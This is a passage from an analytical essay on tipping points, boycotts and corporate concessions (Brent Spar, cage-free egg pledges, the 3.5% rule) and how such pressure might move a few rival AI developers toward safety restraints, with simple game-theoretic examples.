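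Campaigners who rely on petitions and pledges may therefore be recruiting people who would have joined later anyway, which leaves nobody to prompt the rest to join. They often have little alternative, since resistant people are hard to win over. But this suggests that winning over an opponent helps a campaign more than adding another supporter.

Berger, Efferson and Vogt, in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, argue that the standard model of tipping may make people too optimistic because it assumes that everyone has the same preferences. In their model, thresholds depend on how demanding the new behaviour is and on how much people mind being better or worse off than others. Their examples are turning off the lights when leaving a public bathroom, with a tipping point of about 10%, and giving up flights, with a tipping point of 90%. At 90%, tipping can bring in only the last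 tenth of the population. Nobody has measured these illustrative figures, but reviews of many environmental programmes have similarly found larger effects on easy habits than on demanding ones. Berger and colleagues add that the same intervention can provoke a backlash, depending on who is in the population.

### When a choice shows loyalty

In all these games, a player's choice of colour or letter revealed nothing about their politics. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment, run around the US presidential election of November 2020, in which the choice did reveal something about them. The analysis covered 68 online groups that had started with 12 people each, either all Republicans or all Democrats. The players did not know that they shared a party.

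In each round, randomly paired players chose between two buttons, earning 200 points if they matched and 50 if they did not. After a group had settled on one button, the experimenters changed the rewards for a random half of its members, who now received 350 points for choosing the other button, whatever their partner did. The other half kept the original rewards. In some groups the buttons showed the symbols @ and #. In the rest they showed a triumphant Donald Trump and a triumphant Joe Biden, with the same payoffs.

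Ehret and colleagues measured how far the change spread beyond the people they paid, which they call the spillover. If φ is the share of the group with the new rewards and q is the share choosing the new button at the end, then, when q is larger than φ, the spillover is

(q − φ)/(1 − φ).

If half the group has the new rewards and 85% end up choosing the new button, the spillover is 0.35/0.5, or 70% of the maximum. With neutral symbols, the average was 69%. With the politicians' pictures, it was slightly below zero because the few unpaid players who switched were outnumbered by the paid players who refused, though the difference from zero was not statistically significant.

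| Share choosing the new button in the last round | Neutral symbols | Political pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Players with the new rewards | 94% | 66% |
| Players with the old rewards | 76% | 22% |

About a third of the players with the new rewards turned down at least 150 extra points, worth $1.50 in any round that counted towards their pay, rather than press the other side's picture. The groups stayed divided instead of returning to their old agreement, and frequent mismatches cost everyone money.

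The pictures had helped the groups agree at the start, with all the Republican groups settling on Trump and all the Democratic groups on Biden much faster than other groups settled on a symbol. This continued after 7 November, when the news networks declared Biden the winner. Players who felt more strongly about the parties were also less likely to switch, but only when the buttons showed the politicians. No opponents were present to argue with or offend, so the players' own loyalties were apparently enough to stop the cascade.

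Pushing half of each group to change is much more than most campaigns can manage, and it still failed. Outside the laboratory, identity has sometimes made campaigns backfire. Ehret and colleagues cite the Meru District of Kenya in the 1950s, where a council of local male leaders banned female genital cutting. Many people saw the leaders as puppets of the colonial government, and the ban seems to have strengthened commitment to the practice.

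They suggest that campaigners might first try to separate a behaviour from the identity attached to it. Their example is a CNN advertisement from the COVID-19 pandemic that showed a face mask, said it was not a political statement, and then asked people to wear one. They know of no evidence on whether it worked, and they doubt that conservative Republicans trusted CNN much.

### Female genital cutting in Sudan

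Tipping theory has guided real programmes, most famously the effort to end female genital cutting, the removal or injury of part of a girl's genitals for non-medical reasons. According to the theory, parents have their daughters cut because other families expect it of a bride, so a family that stops alone hurts its daughter's chances of marriage. Development workers therefore persuade a number of families in a community to stop and arrange a festival where these families publicly declare that they have done so. If enough families take part, the rest should follow.

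The reasoning fits in one equation. Suppose a successful marriage is worth b to a family, cutting costs it c, and marriages succeed only between families with the same practice. If a share x of families cut, a family that cuts expects xb − c and a family that does not expects (1 − x)b. The two are equal when

x = (b + c)/2b.

If the harm of cutting is a quarter of the benefit of marriage, every family ends up cutting once more than 62.5% do, and below that share the practice dies out. So in a community where every family cuts, a campaign would have to persuade more than 37.5% of them to stop. Nearly every community should therefore have a cutting rate close to zero or close to 100%.

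Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015) tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira, in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* and a longer working paper, *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*. Parents may mislead interviewers about cutting, so the team looked for physical evidence. Families there usually have a girl cut by the summer before she starts school and put henna on her feet when they do, which leaves traces on her toenails for weeks. In 2013, photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls entering school, and doctors giving the routine medical examination asked each girl about "purification", the local term for cutting.

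One community had a cutting rate of 100%. The other 44 had rates spread between zero and 100%, with no gap separating communities that cut from communities that did not. Families who cut their daughters lived next door to families who did not.

The theory could still have been right only if each community contained two separate marriage networks, one that cut and one that did not, so that a mixed rate was an average of two uniform groups. To test this, the team surveyed 2,458 adults. In every community, some said their family would refuse a marriage over the other family's cutting practices and others said it would not. A stable mixture was still impossible when the researchers added such differences to their model. They also tested 2,260 adults for unconscious attitudes towards cut and uncut girls. Two rival norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed only one.

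Efferson and colleagues found that the practice lacked the pattern that tipping depends on. Families seemed to have their own reasons for cutting or not cutting, which a neighbour's declaration might not change. Vogt warned in a University of Zurich summary that public declarations might therefore gather only the families who were already inclined to stop. Paying the four most willing players out of 12 has the same weakness. Efferson and colleagues did not observe a campaign failing over time, and they did not claim that marriage prospects are irrelevant.

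A field experiment in Somalia, where 98% of women have undergone genital cutting, had a more hopeful result. According to *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination*, people overestimated how many others in their community supported infibulation, the most harmful form. Correcting this mistake reduced the probability of infibulation by 39% two years later. As with the poll in San Diego, people acted differently once they knew what others wanted. But a 39% reduction leaves most infibulation in place, and the result covers only one form of cutting, so it is evidence that hidden opinions matter, not that a norm tipped.

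### The 3.5% rule

Protest organizers often cite a much smaller number, 3.5% of the population. The BBC article Robson (2019), *The '3.5% rule'*, popularized the research of the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth. It reported that nonviolent protests were twice as likely to succeed as armed conflicts, and that those engaging that share of the population had never failed to bring about change.

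The 3.5% is the share of a country's whole population that takes part in the largest event of a movement against its government. It does not include people who came only to smaller events or sympathizers who stayed home. In a country of 340 million, it would mean about 12 million people at once. The Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists, quotes Chenoweth as saying that the people in the streets are usually "the tip of the iceberg", with much broader support behind them.

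The 3.5% rule has at least one exception. Chenoweth (2024) reports in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that Bahrain's 2011–2014 uprising drew more than 6% of the population at its peak and still failed decisively. Reaching 3.5% isn't necessary either, since most successful mass nonviolent movements never did.

Chenoweth describes the 3.5% figure as a summary of past movements, not necessarily a guide for future ones. Organization, momentum and leadership probably matter about as much as turnout, and often come before it. A movement that can bring 3.5% of a country to one event has usually built wide support already. A movement that reached the same number by putting all its effort into a single march might get no further.

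The 3.5% and 25% figures also measure different things. The confederates in the naming game had to convert the people around them. Protesters against a government don't need the rest of the country to join them, provided that officials, soldiers or the ruler give way. People trying to change an AI company's policy are in a position closer to the protesters'. But the movements Chenoweth counted were trying to change governments, and customers can leave a company in a way that citizens cannot leave a country, so nobody can use the 3.5% rule to work out how many subscribers would have to cancel before a company changed course.

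### What a campaigner can take from this

In groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly and lose something by acting differently from the rest, a minority can convert nearly everyone, and researchers have sometimes predicted which groups would change. But there is no good reason to apply 25%, or any other single figure, to AI developers. The tipping point depends on what people gain and lose by changing, and it is above one half for companies that would lose money under a new rule whatever their rivals did. A campaign that reduces what developers lose by changing, or increases what they lose by refusing, may achieve more than one that only adds members.

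Identity is harder to overcome, because players with strong loyalties refused clearly available money. If restraining AI companies became one political party's cause, supporters of the other might keep using a product, or defend its maker, partly because the campaigners objected to it. Recruiting more people from the first party would not solve that problem and could make it worse.

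## When a company gives in to outside pressure

Activists have long experience in making companies lose more by refusing their demands. Before the 2000 Sydney Olympics, Greenpeace called for a boycott of Coca-Cola, a sponsor of the Games, because its vending machines used refrigerant gases that contribute to global warming. It urged supporters to cover the machines with posters of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap. Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using the gases by the 2004 Athens Olympics.

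Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, uses the term private politics for campaigns like Greenpeace's, in which activists try to force a company to change its practices without relying on lawmaking or law enforcement. Baron describes a good target as a company that sells to consumers who can easily switch to a competitor, does some real harm, and operates in several countries, so that people in one can punish it for what it does in another. A company that sells machine tools to other businesses is less vulnerable to such a campaign.

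Frontier developers only partly fit this description. A chatbot subscriber can switch companies about as easily as a motorist can, and the ChatGPT boycott depended on that. But developers also sell to businesses and governments, which activists are less likely to persuade.

### The decision rule

A company concedes when it expects to lose more by holding out than by giving in. This rule explains a good deal, although managers can only guess at both losses and also have other motives, including a wish to do the right thing.

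Lost sales are the most obvious harm to a company that resists outside pressure, but they are often the smallest, and damage to its reputation can matter more. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) describes a boycott of Heinz over dolphins killed in catching its StarKist tuna. The director of the group behind the boycott wanted to link a company that sold itself as caring and health-conscious with the slaughter of dolphins. He did not claim that the boycott would reduce Heinz's revenue.

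Staff may protest or leave, and graduates may apply elsewhere. There is little evidence on these effects because studies have measured share prices and press coverage far more than hiring, but recruitment could matter a great deal to AI developers, who compete for a small pool of researchers. Investors may sell their shares or pressure managers. A fall in the share price is mostly investors' estimate of the company's other losses, so it isn't really an extra loss, but it gives executives a figure within a day.

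Officials can add to the pressure on a company. McDonnell et al. found that after a boycott, politicians refunded a larger share of the target's campaign contributions, invited the company to fewer congressional appearances and awarded it fewer government contracts. If lawmakers also impose the change activists want, the company will have endured the fight and still have to comply.

How long a company expects the pressure to last matters as much as how much it hurts. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a boycott as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose as long as it continues and each hopes the other will give up first. If conceding costs a company c a year forever and it discounts the future at a rate r, the concession costs c/r in today's money. A change that costs $1 million a year therefore costs $20 million at a discount rate of 5%. A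 campaign that costs the company $4 million a year would have to last nearly six years to cost as much, so a company that expects the activists to lose interest within months will wait.

The prospect of a law reduces the loss a campaign has to threaten. Suppose the managers see an even chance that lawmakers will soon impose the same change anyway, with paperwork that raises its cost to $1.2 million a year. Holding out then has an expected cost of $12 million even without a campaign, so activists have to threaten only $8 million more.

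Egorov and Harstad's full model adds a regulator. It assumes that the regulator would rather the company reformed itself, since that saves the cost of enforcement, and that the company uses the regulator's patience to delay. In this version, a boycott no longer makes the company more likely to reform itself, but it does make public regulation more likely. They cite Nestlé, which activists boycotted in the 1980s and 1990s over its marketing of infant formula. The boycotts produced no credible voluntary change, but India's government effectively banned the company's promotion of breast-milk substitutes in 2003. Citigroup gave in without a law, but only after a campaign of about four years over its loans to logging and mining companies. During that campaign, students cut up their Citibank cards and activists picketed executives' homes.

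### How often targets concede

Researchers usually estimate that a quarter or slightly more of prominent boycotts win some concession. Management professor Brayden King studied 133 boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that about 25% of the boycotts produced a concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011).

That figure probably overstates how often boycotts succeed, because King's sample includes only those covered by at least one of five national newspapers. Baron thinks a full count would show that most fail. But he also compares the boycott to the presidential veto, which affects far more than the few bills presidents reject, because Congress rewrites bills to avoid it. Companies similarly change their policies to avoid becoming targets, and those changes aren't counted.

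A concession can also be small or unrelated to what the critics asked for. McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts and found that companies responded by publicising more of their good works, such as charitable donations, which improves their image without admitting that the critics have a case. The more press coverage a boycott received, the more they did this. After a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television shows it considered indecent, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional American values on television.

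### Why news coverage matters more than lost sales

King attributes the weak effect on sales partly to habit, since people who denounce a company often keep buying from it. Many boycotters were also never customers. Animal rights activists who boycott KFC, for example, barely reduce its sales. In the 2017 Northwestern IPR interview *Do Boycotts Work?*, he calls media attention the best predictor of a boycott's success, ahead of the number of people who sign a petition or the number of consumers the boycott mobilizes.

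King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, distinguishes two ways to hurt a company. Market disruption harms it financially, which he measured by the fall in its share price. Mediated disruption works through third parties, chiefly the press, which spread the activists' accusation to people who would not otherwise hear it. Share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced and by another 0.7% for each day of national coverage. In an earlier study, King found that companies were most likely to concede when coverage was heavy, especially if their reputation had recently declined.

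Coverage probably predicts success because a news story reaches investors, employees, customers and officials at once, while only the accounts department sees a cancelled purchase. But these studies can't rule out that journalists prefer to cover campaigns with a good case against a vulnerable company, and those campaigns might have won without the coverage.

Protests show the same pattern. King and Sarah Soule analysed 342 protests against American companies covered by The New York Times, as summarised in BYU News' *BYU study*. Share prices fell by 0.4% to 1.0% on average, and by a tenth of a percentage point for each paragraph of coverage. Neither the size of the crowd nor a call for a boycott made a difference. The damage was worse for companies that were seldom in the news, presumably because investors learned something new about them. This is discouraging for anyone campaigning against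 a frontier developer, because the largest ones are constantly in the news and one more critical story gives investors little new information.

The same research suggests that campaigns without a central organization may struggle to get press coverage. Large, formally organized groups attracted more coverage than small or informal ones, perhaps because journalists already knew them. Public demonstrations and celebrity involvement also helped. Hundreds of unconnected critics of an AI company may agree on what they want but have no spokesperson for reporters to call.

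Companies can also use the press themselves. In 1982 Jesse Jackson demanded that the brewer Anheuser-Busch give 15% of its bank deposits, wholesale franchises and purchasing to Black-owned businesses, because Black customers drank 15% of its beer. He threatened a boycott under the slogan "Bud is a dud". The brewer was proud of its record on minority employment, and its vice president Wayman Smith held press conferences in the cities where Jackson was speaking. The chairman refused to meet Jackson until September 1983. Jackson then said that his earlier criticism might have come from "a failure of communication".

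### No majority and no tipping point

In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform of about 14,500 tons, in the North Sea. Greenpeace activists occupied it on 30 April with nine journalists, and German television showed the drenched protesters for three weeks. A Greenpeace campaigner told Shell's German executives that 85% of the country's motorists would join a boycott. Sales at Shell's German stations actually fell by 20% to 30%, and by 40% in some areas. In June Shell dropped the plan, although its studies had indicated that sinking the platform was best for the environment.

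Shell conceded even though most of its German trade carried on. Nobody had to persuade the company's engineers, a majority of drivers, or any other oil company. In the threshold models, a person changes because enough others have changed, whereas under the concession rule, a company changes because refusing has become too expensive. A minority of customers can make refusing too expensive, and so can a few activists with a striking photograph. The 25% threshold for overturning a name in the laboratory does not apply here. A company may well concede if 3% of its customers leave and the change costs 1% of profits, but losing a quarter of its customers might not be enough if the change costs half its profits.

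Once a norm passes a tipping point, people keep to it because everybody else does. Outside pressure can change a company's behavior without a tipping point, but the change then lacks that support. The company has reason to go back on its word as soon as the pressure drops or the promise becomes more expensive to keep.

### The cage-free egg campaigns

Animal welfare groups have probably used this method more systematically than anyone else. Many egg producers keep hens in wire cages that give each bird less space than a sheet of paper. Campaigners ask restaurants, retailers, hotels and food manufacturers to announce a date after which they will buy only cage-free eggs. Many groups work through the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 95 organizations in 75 countries, so these campaigns are more coordinated than most of the pressure on AI developers.

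The groups concentrate on named companies instead of asking shoppers to give up caged eggs. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, a campaign page from 2026, lists six brands, including Unilever and Aldi Süd, and lets visitors send a message to their executives. A targeted company takes all the harm from the campaign, and its competitors can see what awaits them. Some groups cooperate with companies and others confront them, a division of labour that Baron (2012) also describes in theory. The groups also use praise. Johnston, in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, gives the example of Mercy For Animals commending the restaurant chain Popeyes for a pledge on chicken welfare. He reads it as a signal to Popeyes' competitors that they would be rewarded for acting and punished for refusing.

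Campaigners estimate that the request raises the cost of a single ingredient by a low double-digit percentage. Suppose a restaurant chain has $1 billion in annual revenue, spends 30% of it on food, and spends 2% of its food budget on eggs. Its egg bill is $6 million, and a 15% premium adds $900,000 a year, or 0.09% of revenue. If the chain pays that premium indefinitely, the present value is $18 million at a 5% discount rate. If its shares are also worth $1 billion, King's averages imply that the announcement of a boycott and two days of national coverage would reduce their value by about $19 million. Share prices recover, so managers might not count all of that as a loss, but the similar size of the two figures helps explain why so many of them signed.

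By 2024 food companies had made nearly 2,600 cage-free egg pledges worldwide, according to Agri Marketing's *NEW DATA SHOWS 89% OF CAGE-FREE EGG COMMITMENTS ARE FULFILLED*. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reported that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges that fell due by 2024. That figure comes from the campaigners and covers only 1,147 companies, as Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* notes. It leaves out the large share of pledges that fell due later, and it gives a small café chain the same weight as a supermarket giant.

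Many companies had chosen 2025 as their deadline, and the results since then have been worse. The supermarket chain Kroger missed its target, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Ohlemeier (2026), in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, reported that some U.S. manufacturers reached 100% while others, including Land O'Lakes, fell short of pledges they had made a decade before. Mukha (2026), in *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China*, found that most businesses that had promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 had not delivered.

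Companies have mostly kept their promises where campaigners and customers were watching. *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, November 2026), a campaigners' press release, draws on the companies' own reports.

| Company | North America or Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| IHG (share of hotels aligned with its pledge, 2025) | 99.2% in the US | 0% in Greater China |
| Marriott (share of egg spending at managed properties, 2025) | 90.84% in the US | 59.13% in Greater China |
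| Unilever (share of eggs) | 100% in Europe and North America | 7% in Asia and Oceania (2023) |

Unilever says it will end its global cage-free commitment. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and Sodexo has given itself until 2035 in countries where supply is still developing. The Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever for its progress in August 2025, but by the following September The Humane League had put the company on its list of six. Part of the reason for these changes is that cage-free eggs are harder to find in much of Asia. But a company that had come to regard caged eggs as unacceptable would probably not have dropped the goal so readily.

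Laws also account for some of the successes. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that ten US states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, and that the European Union banned the barest cages from 2012. Some companies were therefore pledging changes that the law would soon have required anyway. By August 2025, 45.7% of American laying hens lived without cages, but nobody can say exactly how much of that was due to the pledges.

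### Whether the method works on AI developers

The main objection to copying these campaigns comes from campaigners with experience of them. Switching eggs is cheap, and a company knows roughly what it will cost in advance. A developer that slows down or restricts its most capable models may fall behind its rivals, and nobody knows how much that would cost. Google held more than 90% of the web search market when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but by December it had reportedly declared a "code red" over the chatbot.

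Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose a tenth of its customers by delaying its next model for six months. The delay would cost it $2 billion a year for as long as those customers stayed away. As a share of revenue, that is about 110 times what the eggs cost the restaurant chain. Under the concession rule, a campaign would have to threaten a loss on that scale to win the delay, and boycotts have rarely come close.

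The race among developers makes holding out riskier too. If a small lead is worth billions, a campaign that distracts executives, drives away a few key researchers or delays a data centre does more harm than it would to a company with a secure position. One campaigner who had made the objection became less sure of it for this reason. I think the objection still holds for the largest requests, because agreeing to a delay would certainly give up the lead, whereas a campaign only might damage it.

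Much of what advocacy groups ask of AI developers costs far less than a delay. A developer can publish its safety framework, say which outsiders tested a model, or explain when its government contracts depart from its public usage rules. If publishing a document takes $1 million of staff time, the cost is 0.005% of the same developer's revenue, proportionally far less than the eggs cost. Cheap requests can still be worth winning, as they were for the hens. Journalists and employees can also check the company's conduct against a published rule.

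Publishing a policy is somewhat riskier than it looks, because activists can use it to demand more. The oil company BP promoted itself as environmentally responsible in the late 1990s, and a Greenpeace campaigner said in 2001 that this had given activists "the impetus to push them to fulfill the implicit promises they've made". Johnston worries about the same thing in AI, and criticised a campaign that attacked developers' safety policies as inadequate and used executives' candid remarks about catastrophic risk against them. If a company gets more abuse for an imperfect policy than it got for having none, its rivals will learn to publish nothing. Campaigners can reduce that risk by acknowledging a real improvement before they ask for the next one.

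The wording of the request also matters. Food companies readily promised to care about animal welfare but were much more reluctant to promise eggs that met a named certifier's standard, because anyone could then tell whether they had kept the promise. A developer can likewise agree to "responsible testing" without changing what it does. A commitment to have a named outside body test every new model, and to publish the results, would require more of the developer and be much harder to fake.

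Many requests fall between those that cost a developer little and a halt to development. Turning down a military contract or refusing to train on books without a licence, for example, would cost a developer some business. How much depends largely on whether rivals accept the same limits.

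## Whether tipping can occur among a few rival companies

The difference between 20% and 25% participation matters in a crowd of a thousand, but in an industry with six leading developers, one company is 17% and two are 33%. Tipping points of 18% and 33% would both mean two companies, so the percentage matters less than which companies move. Threshold models can still apply to so few, because a company can wait for its rivals to move just as a bystander waits for others to riot. But in these models, a cascade occurs only if each company that moves makes moving more attractive to the rest.

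### A game with six companies

Suppose campaigners ask six rival developers to adopt some restraint that costs each company 4 units of profit. A company that stays out suffers a reputational penalty of 2 units for each rival that has adopted. It adopts once the penalty is at least as large as the cost.

If one company commits itself to the restraint, the others face a penalty of 2 for not adopting it and stay out. If two commit, the other four face a penalty of 4 and all adopt it. Every company then has five adopting rivals, so leaving would save it 4 but bring a penalty of 10, and even the first two no longer need their commitment. If three companies dropped out together, the other three would still keep to the restraint.

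Now suppose a company that stays out also wins 8k/5 in business from the adopters, perhaps because it sells what they refuse to sell. The net penalty for staying out is then 2k/5, which is only 2 even when all five rivals have adopted. Adopting still costs 4, so even five committed companies could not bring in the sixth.

Smaller gains from staying out make tipping harder without ruling it out.

| Business a lone holdout wins from five adopters | Net penalty per adopting rival | Committed companies needed to tip the rest |
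|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.4 | No number is enough |

When a holdout wins nothing, the companies are in a matching game, where each does best to adopt the restraint if enough rivals have. When a holdout wins 8, they are in a defection game, where each does best to stay out whatever the others do. The cost of the restraint and the public's disapproval are the same in both games.

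Even in the matching game, the companies end up worse off, since each of the six loses 4 where none lost anything before. *Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther 2007) uses the term entrapment for cases where choices that reinforce one another lead a group to an outcome most of its members like less. Campaigners won't mind, because the restraint benefits the public. But executives who expect this outcome have a reason to talk the first two companies out of moving.

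### Which company moves

Heal and Kunreuther studied tipping in games with a limited number of players, using ten in their examples. Tipping depends on each adoption raising the others' gain from adopting, and in a small group each adoption has to raise it by a lot. Suppose each rival that adopts adds 0.7 to the penalty for not adopting. A company with only five rivals would never follow if adopting had a cost of 4, because the penalty would rise by at most 3.5. In an industry of twenty, the same company would follow after six rivals had adopted.

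Under some simplifying assumptions, Heal and Kunreuther prove that the smallest group able to tip the rest consists of the players whose adoption most increases the others' gain from adopting. Suppose one of the six developers is so prominent that its adoption adds 4 to the penalty for staying out, while each of the others adds 1.5. The prominent company can bring in everyone by itself. Two smaller ones, a third of the industry, would produce a penalty of 3, and nobody would follow them.

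In another of their examples, one player out of ten determines whether the others move. Staying put is worth 0.91 to player 1, 1.82 to player 2 and so on up to 9.1 for player 10, while moving is worth the number of other players who have moved. If player 10 moves, player 1 follows, then player 2, and eventually all the rest. Nobody else can start this alone, and player 10 can reverse it by moving back. But he is the only player who does better when nobody moves (9.1) than when everyone does (9), so he needs a push from outside. Similarly, paying the most resistant of Efferson's players moved the others furthest. A campaign may therefore gain most by targeting the developer that least wants the restraint.

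Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes his company has moved its rivals toward responsible practices through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he reports, those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this the Race to the Top and says it works better for a company in the lead. In the terms of the game, a company that doesn't adopt the practice loses recruits, and loses more as the practice becomes better known.

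This is one executive's account of his own company's influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that candidates may cite a practice to seem a good fit, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters. He also objects that a company that stays ahead to set an example encourages the others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

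Early adopters can also make a change cheaper for those who follow. Heal and Kunreuther give the example of air bags, which Mercedes-Benz first fitted to a few cars at very high cost and which became much cheaper once other manufacturers made them standard. A developer that publishes a good method for testing models might likewise make testing cheaper for its rivals, without anybody having to shame them into it.

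### Sorting real policies

Publishing a document about how a model should behave is close to the matching game. It takes some staff time, few customers will leave because of it, and a company without such a document looks worse each time a rival publishes one. Naming the outsiders who tested a model is similar.

Refusing a profitable use is closer to the defection game, because the customer still wants the service and can go to any company that still offers it. Suppose a kind of work is worth $60 million a year, split equally among the companies willing to do it. When all six are willing, each earns $10 million. After four have refused, the other two earn $30 million each, and the last company left would earn the full $60 million, so each refusal increases the revenue the next company would give up by refusing.

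Paying publishers for training data probably falls between the two. A holdout saves about the same amount in licence fees however many of its rivals pay, so enough disapproval could still tip the industry. A policy can also change from one kind to the other. If large customers began to insist on suppliers that refuse certain work, the refusing companies would gain business instead of losing it.

The events of 12 September 2026 involved both kinds. That day Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*.

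Endorsements spread quickly in what looked like a norm cascade, but an endorsement is easy to give, and a company might find it awkward to withhold one once its rivals have given theirs. Slowing down alone is much harder. In a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) notes that Anthropic had said a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing.

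*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) distinguishes steps a company can take alone from steps that require others. Anthropic committed, without waiting for anyone, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. But common limits on the rate of progress require the whole industry, and limits that include China require governments.

### When racing endangers the racers

Slowing down differs from refusing a customer because a disaster caused by a reckless developer could ruin that developer too. If the danger is great enough, this alone can turn a defection game into a matching game.

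*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how tipping can occur between two companies competing for a prize. Two companies that always develop safely earn 59 each, while a safe company facing an unsafe one earns 5.4. An unsafe company earns 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one, but with probability p it loses everything. If p is 0.6, an unsafe company can expect about 49 against a safe rival, less than the 59 it would earn by developing safely. Against an unsafe rival it can expect about 27, far more than the 5.4 it would earn by developing safely. So whether both companies are safe or both are unsafe, neither gains by switching alone. Whatever the rival does, unsafe development is better when p is below about 0.515, and safe development is better when p is above about 0.921.

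These cut-offs follow from the payoffs chosen for the game, and few executives can believe that their next model has a 50% chance of destroying the company. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the race to more than two companies. In every round, each safe company still bears a cost that its unsafe rivals avoid, and the rivals' risk affects them only later.

In a more detailed model, the level of danger that matters is much lower. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm therefore adds to its own danger by pulling ahead, but not by catching up.

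When risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they advance no faster than safety research once they catch up with it, even without an agreement or government involvement. When risk is in between, either pattern can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Firms can more easily stay at the pace of safety research when that research moves faster or when they are more willing to wait for profits. But a race is possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

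Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, so that profits grow by 4% a year if both race and by 2% if both keep pace with the research. If being ahead of safety research carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms do better by holding back together once that risk exceeds 2% a year. Even then, either might be tempted to pull ahead while the other holds back.

Secrecy increases that temptation. A firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds if its internal progress becomes visible only after a delay, and Fudenberg and Koh find that longer delays make pacing harder to sustain. This is a good argument for evaluators inside the companies, provided they can tell outsiders what they see. A campaign for more disclosure could therefore do more for a slowdown than its modest demand suggests, because one company can adopt disclosure alone.

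### How norms spread among governments

Governments are also a small and unequal population, and Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm among them into three stages. In the first, people with strong convictions, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few governments to lead. These entrepreneurs often have to break existing norms to get attention, as the suffragettes did when they smashed windows and refused to pay taxes.

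In the second stage, the norm cascade, campaigners and governments that have already adopted the norm praise other governments that adopt it and criticise those that don't. Governments respond to this pressure because they want other countries to see them as legitimate, they want to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalization, people stop debating the norm, just as few now ask whether armies should spare medical staff. Professional training helps because it teaches newcomers what their colleagues take for granted. Engineers who move between AI developers could similarly carry norms with them.

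Many norms never reach the second stage. The temperance movement was powerful and shared many organizers with the campaigns for women's suffrage and against slavery, but its norm against alcohol never reached a tipping point.

Finnemore and Sikkink's estimate of about a third rests largely on two cases, women's suffrage and the land mine ban. Sixty states supported the ban by May 1997, and more than twice as many did by December. A third of six companies is two, which is also the number needed in the matching game, but this is a coincidence. If restraint lowered a company's payoff by 5 instead of 4, three companies would be needed.

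Their idea of critical states is more useful for AI. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them, and a developer with no military customers similarly adds little by renouncing military work. A state can also be critical because others respect it, as when Nelson Mandela's South Africa influenced its neighbours by supporting the ban. A developer with a reputation for caution might have similar influence, but rivals may expect it to adopt every restraint and so learn little when it does.

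The comparison with governments is weakest where companies compete most directly. A company that turns away a customer usually loses the money to a rival, whereas a government that gave women the vote lost nothing to its neighbours. Suffrage is therefore a better guide to how published policies spread than to how refusals to serve customers spread.

A norm's content also affects how easily it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms spread best when they concern physical harm to vulnerable people and the cause is easy to trace. If so, a rule against chatbots encouraging teenagers to harm themselves should spread more easily than a limit on how fast models improve.

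### Governments that take sides

A government can also change the payoffs for all six companies. If adopters lose a public contract worth 3, adopting costs 7, and tipping the matching game takes four committed companies instead of two. If the government instead charges holdouts 2, one committed company is enough. Heal and Kunreuther point out that regulators who want a change need to persuade only the companies able to tip the rest.

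A government can also punish the company that adopts a rule first, as Anthropic found when it kept limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. A rival that saw this would consider restraint riskier, even if it privately agreed with the rule.

The American government gave developers mixed signals in September 2026. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But by the end of the month, the White House Accord called for steps that Amodei considers similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. A company would have had trouble predicting whether Washington would reward it for going first.

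### Developers who ignore the norm

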